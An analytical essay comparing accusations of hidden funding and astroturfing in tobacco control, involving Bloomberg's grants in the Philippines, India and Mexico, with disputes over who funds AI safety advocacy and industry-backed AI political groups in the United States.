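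Ana Rivera, the official who oversaw the project, said her office had only about 4 million pesos for all of 2016 and could not afford to hire researchers. The grant came to about 7.5 million pesos, and the agency later returned 1.6 million of it, according to Valderama's *Emasculating the FDA* (2022). The agency spent roughly 1.7 million pesos of Bloomberg's money a year, a large sum for an office of that size. Much of it paid temporary staff to review research and foreign rules on e-cigarettes and on heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it.

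In October 2020 the agency held an online hearing on its proposed rules for these products. It disclosed the grant only when members of Congress asked about its funding. The agency completed the rules on December 1, and the next day two members, Deogracias Victor Savellano and Estrellita Suansing, called for an investigation, according to ABS-CBN News' *The controversial legislative journey of the vape bill*.

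The committee accepted that Philippine law lets the agency take grants, but questioned whether it should have asked for money from an organisation that wanted to ban or restrict the products the agency was about to regulate. It also said the agency should have disclosed the grant at the start of the consultation. It concluded that officials "may be held administratively liable" and called for an audit. It suspected that the temporary staff had been biased, but didn't identify any rule that Bloomberg had dictated.

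Americans for Tax Reform's *Bloomberg exposed foreign meddling tobacco and vaping policy Philippines* accuses Bloomberg's charity of "effectively buying off" the agency. Representative Sharon Garin called the donation "tantamount to bribery", according to the trade publication Tobacco Asia. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Bloomberg's Philanthro-Colonialism* claims that the agency took the money in exchange for adopting policies Bloomberg endorsed. The agreement did limit the money to an agreed work plan and let the donor's agents inspect the project. But the agency had drafted the plan, and its officials said they had promised only to develop a system of regulation.

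They also pointed out that they had rejected the total ban several advocacy groups wanted. The health department had classed e-cigarettes as pharmaceutical products in 2014, almost three years before the project began. Ariel Ronquillo of the Civil Service Commission told the committee that accepting the grant broke no law, and that it would have done so only if the donor had interfered directly in making the rules. (His commission had received a Bloomberg grant too, so he was not an entirely detached witness.)

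This is a good answer to the claim that Bloomberg bought the rules, but it doesn't explain why the agency waited for members of Congress to ask about the grant.

The committee did not apply its standards evenly. In the same report, it urged the Civil Service Commission to hurry its review of a 2010 memorandum that restricts officials' dealings with tobacco companies, and argued that the government should be able to accept donations from the tobacco industry, with some limits on communication. Concern about donors who want to influence tobacco policy applies at least as much to companies that sell tobacco.

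### The accusers' own ties to tobacco money

Savellano represents a tobacco-growing province and told the committee that he had a duty to protect its farmers, which is an open and ordinary political interest. Other ties were less visible. Villaruel (2021), in *Philippines*, reports that Philip Morris gave about $13.4 million to charitable causes in the country in 2020, up from $2.9 million in 2019, mostly through one local foundation. That foundation sent pandemic aid to the city represented by Rufus Rodriguez, one of the agency's fiercest critics, and to places or organisations linked with Savellano, Suansing and two other critics.

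Valderama adds that some lawmakers who questioned the agency had gone on industry-sponsored trips to tobacco facilities in Europe. Aid to a city does not go to its congressman, and hospitals needed protective equipment in 2020. But the agency's critics had not accepted a similar excuse when the agency said the grant went to the institution and not to any official.

The timing of the investigation also made people suspicious. Between the committee's two hearings, the House passed a bill that would move vaping regulation from the agency to the trade department and lower the minimum age for buying vaping products from 21 to 18. Representative Rozzano Rufino Biazon, who defended the agency, told ABS-CBN News that the sequence gave the impression of a demolition job. Suansing denied that any industry had influenced her and said she only wanted to know whether donations affected the agency's decisions.

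The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates (CAPHRA), a vaping group, took part in the hearings and publicised the affair. It also published a list of at least 36 grants from Bloomberg to seven Philippine organisations, which Manila Bulletin's *Local anti-vaping groups also received millions of grant money from Bloomberg* reproduces. The organisations used some of this money to campaign publicly for higher tobacco taxes and graphic health warnings.

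CAPHRA's link to tobacco money is indirect. It was formerly affiliated with the International Network of Nicotine Consumer Organisations, according to the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance, or SEATCA (2025). SEATCA (2024) reports that the network had a grant from the Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World between November 2018 and March 2023. The network's 34 member organisations are mostly vaping associations that describe themselves as consumer-led, according to Tobacco Tactics' *International Network of Nicotine Consumer Organisations (INNCO)*. About a million Filipinos used e-cigarettes or heated tobacco, so a group that opposed restrictions could well have had real supporters even if a cigarette company had funded part of its network.

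SEATCA isn't neutral either. Tobacco Asia lists it among the organisations Bloomberg funds. The journalists who investigated the agency's accusers are also not entirely independent. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the programme that produced Villaruel's article. The Union paid for Valderama's on behalf of STOP, an anti-tobacco watchdog, and STOP also helped fund the one by ABS-CBN News. All three articles disclose this support. Their facts may be accurate, but when one donor supports the regulator, the advocates and the reporters, readers have fewer independent ways to check them.

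### India and Mexico

Indian charities need a government licence to receive foreign money. In 2016 the home ministry drafted a note about Bloomberg's funding of tobacco work, with a chart that traced money from Bloomberg Philanthropies through the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids to five licensed Indian groups. According to Reuters' *Bloomberg charity scrutinized by India for anti-tobacco funding, lobbying*, the ministry said Bloomberg Philanthropies was using the groups for lobbying. The ministry then declined to renew the licence of at least one of them, the Institute of Public Health in Bengaluru, partly because of the note. The institute said it had not known about the investigation into Bloomberg Philanthropies.

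Reuters' *Delhi govt bars Bloomberg-funded charity body from tobacco control work* reports that the note credited the charity with successful lobbying for larger health warnings on cigarette packs and expressed concern that it was "targeting" Indian tobacco businesses. The ministry had shown that a foreign donor paid for lobbying, which raises a fair question about who should influence Indian law. But it had not shown that the groups had hidden the money or invented supporters.

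Critics say the government has used the licensing law to silence charities, according to NDTV's *Bloomberg charity investigated for lobbying against tobacco*. Governance Now's *PHFI denies lobbying with parliamentarians on tobacco control policy* (2017) reports that the Public Health Foundation of India also lost its licence in 2017, and denied the ministry's claim that it had lobbied parliamentarians and the media on tobacco. The Wire's *Stop interfering in health sector NGO efforts to reduce tobacco* reports that a doctor at the Tata hospital asked for an investigation into whether the tobacco lobby had instigated the reports against health charities, but this request doesn't establish that it had.

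The Mexican accusation is much less substantial. A post on a vaping forum, *Scandal in Mexico*, cites Roberto Sussman, a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, who objected to the influence of organisations related to Bloomberg Philanthropies on policy on safer nicotine products. The post also says that legislators proposed a tobacco reform without involving civil society. Bloomberg's partners did work on that reform. *Global Tobacco Control Case Study Mexico*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, says that the Campaign helped local organisations plan their public relations and that one of them, Salud Justa, held press conferences at critical points in the bill's progress.

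The Campaign published this account itself, so it was evidently not hiding its role. Ethos, a Mexican think tank, also names The Union and Bloomberg Philanthropies as its funders in the opening pages of *Transparency and Accountability Mechanisms in the Design and Implementation of Tobacco Control*.

A subtler criticism applies in all three countries. According to Tobacco Asia's summary of her argument, Michelle Minton thinks the Campaign coordinates people who then appear to agree independently. Five groups that share a funder and a public relations adviser provide less independent evidence than five that reached the same view separately. A legislator who receives a letter from each group may not know about these ties even if every group lists its funder on its website, so the groups should name the funder in their letters.

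### Fellows in Congress

The best-known early accusation against AI safety's main funder was about staff in Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

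A 1970 American law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and other organisations run similar programmes. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. That rule would prevent an obvious conflict of interest, but it might also rule out most fellowships on AI, since people willing to pay for expertise usually care about what Congress does with it. Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts, and Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said he hoped it would.

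Both organisations said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This suggests the programme began with a preference for people interested in the funder's concerns but did not require them to agree with the funder.

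Astroturf is the wrong word for Horizon's programme, because its fellows weren't posing as concerned constituents. The complaint about hidden funding is stronger. Politico could identify fellows from Horizon's website, but Open Philanthropy's spokesman wouldn't say how much it had spent since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer a question about Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's budget. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said there should be full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Publishing those two numbers would have answered part of his objection with little downside.

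### The $1 billion and the $43 billion

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, attributed Americans' distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors. She put the donors' combined giving at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source.

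The $1 billion total is plausible, and Weiss-Blatt is right that the funding is concentrated. But she was counting money to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which includes a great deal of technical research, while Sacks described it as propaganda money. The former Center for AI Policy employee guessed that direct advocacy gets 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, with a range of 1 to 15 percent. That would make the advocacy share of $1 billion about $25 million, with a range of $10 million to $150 million. Fellowships, policy research and journalism would add to this, but technical alignment research would count as propaganda only under a very broad definition.

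*The $43 Billion Machine*, published in 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a far larger total. It describes a political and philanthropic network centred on Moskovitz and the people behind Anthropic. Its headline sum combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion in pledges.

| Part of the total | Amount | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | $37.8 billion | 86% | Money that donors have promised but not yet given |
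| Coefficient Giving's grants | $3.9 billion | 9% | Grants for all causes, with global health the largest |
| Other past spending | $2.0 billion | 5% | Money from other donors, apparently including political gifts |

Anthropic's seven founders made promises worth roughly $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. The pledges add up to almost the same amount, so the founders' promises probably account for most of the total. The total therefore rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation.

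Weiss-Blatt's figure of $1 billion for AI risk is about 2 percent of the $43.7 billion. Doubling it to allow for the growth of grants in 2026 would leave it below 5 percent. Direct advocacy would be less than 0.1 percent of the total at $25 million and about 0.3 percent at $150 million.

The network's political giving is larger, at more than $611 million, and 99.8 percent of it went to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of that. Republicans have good reason to consider this when someone describes the movement as nonpartisan. Still, a donation to a Democratic candidate may have nothing to do with AI, and the total includes donations from people such as Reed Hastings of Netflix and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had many other political interests.

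According to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. These ties help explain Bull Moose's interest in Democratic donors, but they aren't evidence that an AI company paid for the report.

### Humans First

The most specific accusation of astroturfing in AI safety is in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article about Humans First. The group describes itself as a nonpartisan movement that puts the future of AI "in the hands of everyday people". According to the article, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient, and incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later.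 The article says the group's website does not name them as founders.

If the Dossier's account is right, Humans First has misled people about its origins. Someone who joins a citizens' movement would want to know that professional AI safety advocates had set it up. Incorporation records can show who signed the papers, but not whether the two men acted for their employer or who paid for the group. The Dossier quotes no reply from the men, the Center or Humans First, so its account is best treated as a serious allegation.

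The link to Coefficient is even weaker, because a grant to the Center does not show that Coefficient paid for a project by two of the Center's staff. A group meant to win over conservatives would also have been an odd choice for Good Ventures, which had declined to fund some right-of-centre advocacy on AI.

The Dossier also weakens its own case about the supporters by accepting that the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck came to fear AI through their own conservative beliefs. It says the organisers "harvested" those views, but organisers of almost every political coalition do the same. The Dossier claims that the group's Instagram account originally consisted almost entirely of people from organisations linked to effective altruism, which is more worrying. Attendance at the group's town halls and its number of small donors would be better evidence of whether it has since found the everyday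 people it claims to represent.

### The industry's paid messengers

Allies of AI companies have built their own political network. Leading the Future, a Super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir. The PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

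In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about the threat from China. She found out because the agency had invited her to join the campaign. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) quotes her article at length. A suggested script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who posted about parenting and family life labelled their videos as advertisements but did not say who had paid for them.

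This comes close to the textbook definition of astroturf. The influencers were real people, and some may have agreed with what they said, but their followers could not tell that a political group had arranged and paid for the messages.

Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that the contractor had done so without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later connected Build American AI with two X accounts, one that mocked people who fear AI and another that posed as such a person and posted violent messages, including a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is sound, somebody working for the industry's side was inventing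 an opponent to discredit the real ones, which goes well beyond anything documented against AI safety groups.

Critics sometimes overstate OpenAI's part in this. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network OpenAI-funded, but the known money came from Brockman, who gave $25 million, and his wife. OpenAI says it has given no money to either organisation and does not direct Leading the Future. But Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, helped set up the Super PAC, and Obsolete reports that the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message. OpenAI again denied being a funder. A congressional aide could reasonably assume that the network reflects the views of OpenAI's leaders, but that doesn't prove the company has secretly paid for it.

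### Who pays for Public First Action

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that favours AI safeguards, supports a network of Super PACs on the other side of these elections. Anthropic gave the group $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. The group sent at least $5.5 million to its Super PACs. Transformer worked out that this money must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name.

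Six people had given to the Super PACs directly, so their names were public. The largest of these donors, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep other donors anonymous "seems pretty standard". Many political groups do this, but the practice is harder for Public First Action to defend because it lists accountability and transparency as its top issue in AI policy.

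Leading the Future has been more open than Public First Action about the money behind its election advertisements. Its Super PAC discloses all of its donors, while some of the money behind Public First Action's election advertisements is anonymous. Leading the Future's network also includes Build American AI, which mainly tries to influence public opinion about AI and keeps its donors anonymous. Voters therefore cannot find out whose money Build American AI used to pay an influencer to talk about China.

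### Whether donors made people afraid of AI

Sacks cited polling as evidence that donors had changed public opinion. In it, 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. This difference doesn't show that opinion in either country had changed. The two countries also differ in their governments, news media and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people answer.

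A proper test would compare poll results in the United States with those in other rich democracies where Moskovitz and Tuna's grantees had done little public work. It would use a question that pollsters had asked in the same words since before 2015, when the two began giving on AI. If fear rose mainly in America as the grants grew, that would support Sacks's accusation. If it rose everywhere after chatbots became popular, people's experience of the products would better explain it.

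The questions would also have to cover different fears separately. The donors have mostly paid for work on catastrophic risks, so their influence should show up first in answers about loss of control or human extinction. A rise in worry about cheating at school or losing a job would be weak evidence for Sacks's claim, even if it made people less favourable towards AI overall.

The size of the budgets also makes his explanation doubtful. Leading the Future raised $125 million in a single year, several times the estimated $20 million a year for direct safety advocacy. If money alone decided what people thought of AI, one would expect public opinion to favor the industry. Obsolete makes a similar argument about Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation message in September 2026 warned that AI could kill everyone. The message got more than 100 million views on X in a day, which no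 donor could easily have bought. But views don't measure agreement, and years of funded research may have made the warning easier to believe.

Funded persuasion can produce real opinions. The Truth campaign openly tried to change what American teenagers thought about smoking, and a teenager who decided against cigarettes after seeing one of its advertisements still held that opinion sincerely. Critics have a stronger complaint against a donor if the messages were false or the audience didn't know who was speaking. Bloomberg's claim about vaping and children's IQ, for example, was false, although he made it under his own name.

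### Whether concealment or concentration does the damage

The accusations about funding and supporters are true of some of these groups but not others. Nobody has yet shown that any of them manufactured public opinion.

| Group | Did it hide its funding? | Are its supporters fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine Food and Drug Administration | Yes, until lawmakers asked in 2020 | Does not apply to a public agency |
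| Bloomberg's partners in India and Mexico | Not shown | Not shown, though the groups may look more independent of each other than they are |
| Horizon | Partly; the funder was known, but not its total spending | Does not apply; it places staff |
| Humans First | Its founders, allegedly; its funding is unclear | Unproven |
| Public First Action | Yes, for at least $5.5 million in election money | Not shown |
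| Leading the Future and Build American AI | The Super PAC names its donors, but the nonprofit does not | Paid influencers did not name their sponsor; reporters also link the nonprofit to two deceptive accounts |

In the Philippines, the agency did the most avoidable damage by concealing its grant. The grant was small and legal, and the agency could have mentioned it at the start of the October 2020 hearing. Lawmakers would still have objected to Bloomberg, but they could not have accused the agency of hiding the grant, which was the easiest complaint to prove.

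Sharing a donor hurt the Indian groups, because an official who distrusted Bloomberg could treat five organisations as a single foreign campaign. Their openness did not protect them, even though they had licences to receive foreign money and the ministry knew enough about their funding to chart it. Sacks could make a similar accusation against AI safety groups without uncovering a secret, since one grantmaker supplied about 72 percent of the field's listed money in 2025.

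A movement with ten donors of similar size would be harder to describe as one man's project. A hidden grant could still embarrass it, but one from a dominant funder embarrasses more organisations. If The Dossier is right about Humans First, opponents will use that against every organisation that has taken Coefficient's money, including those that have always disclosed it.
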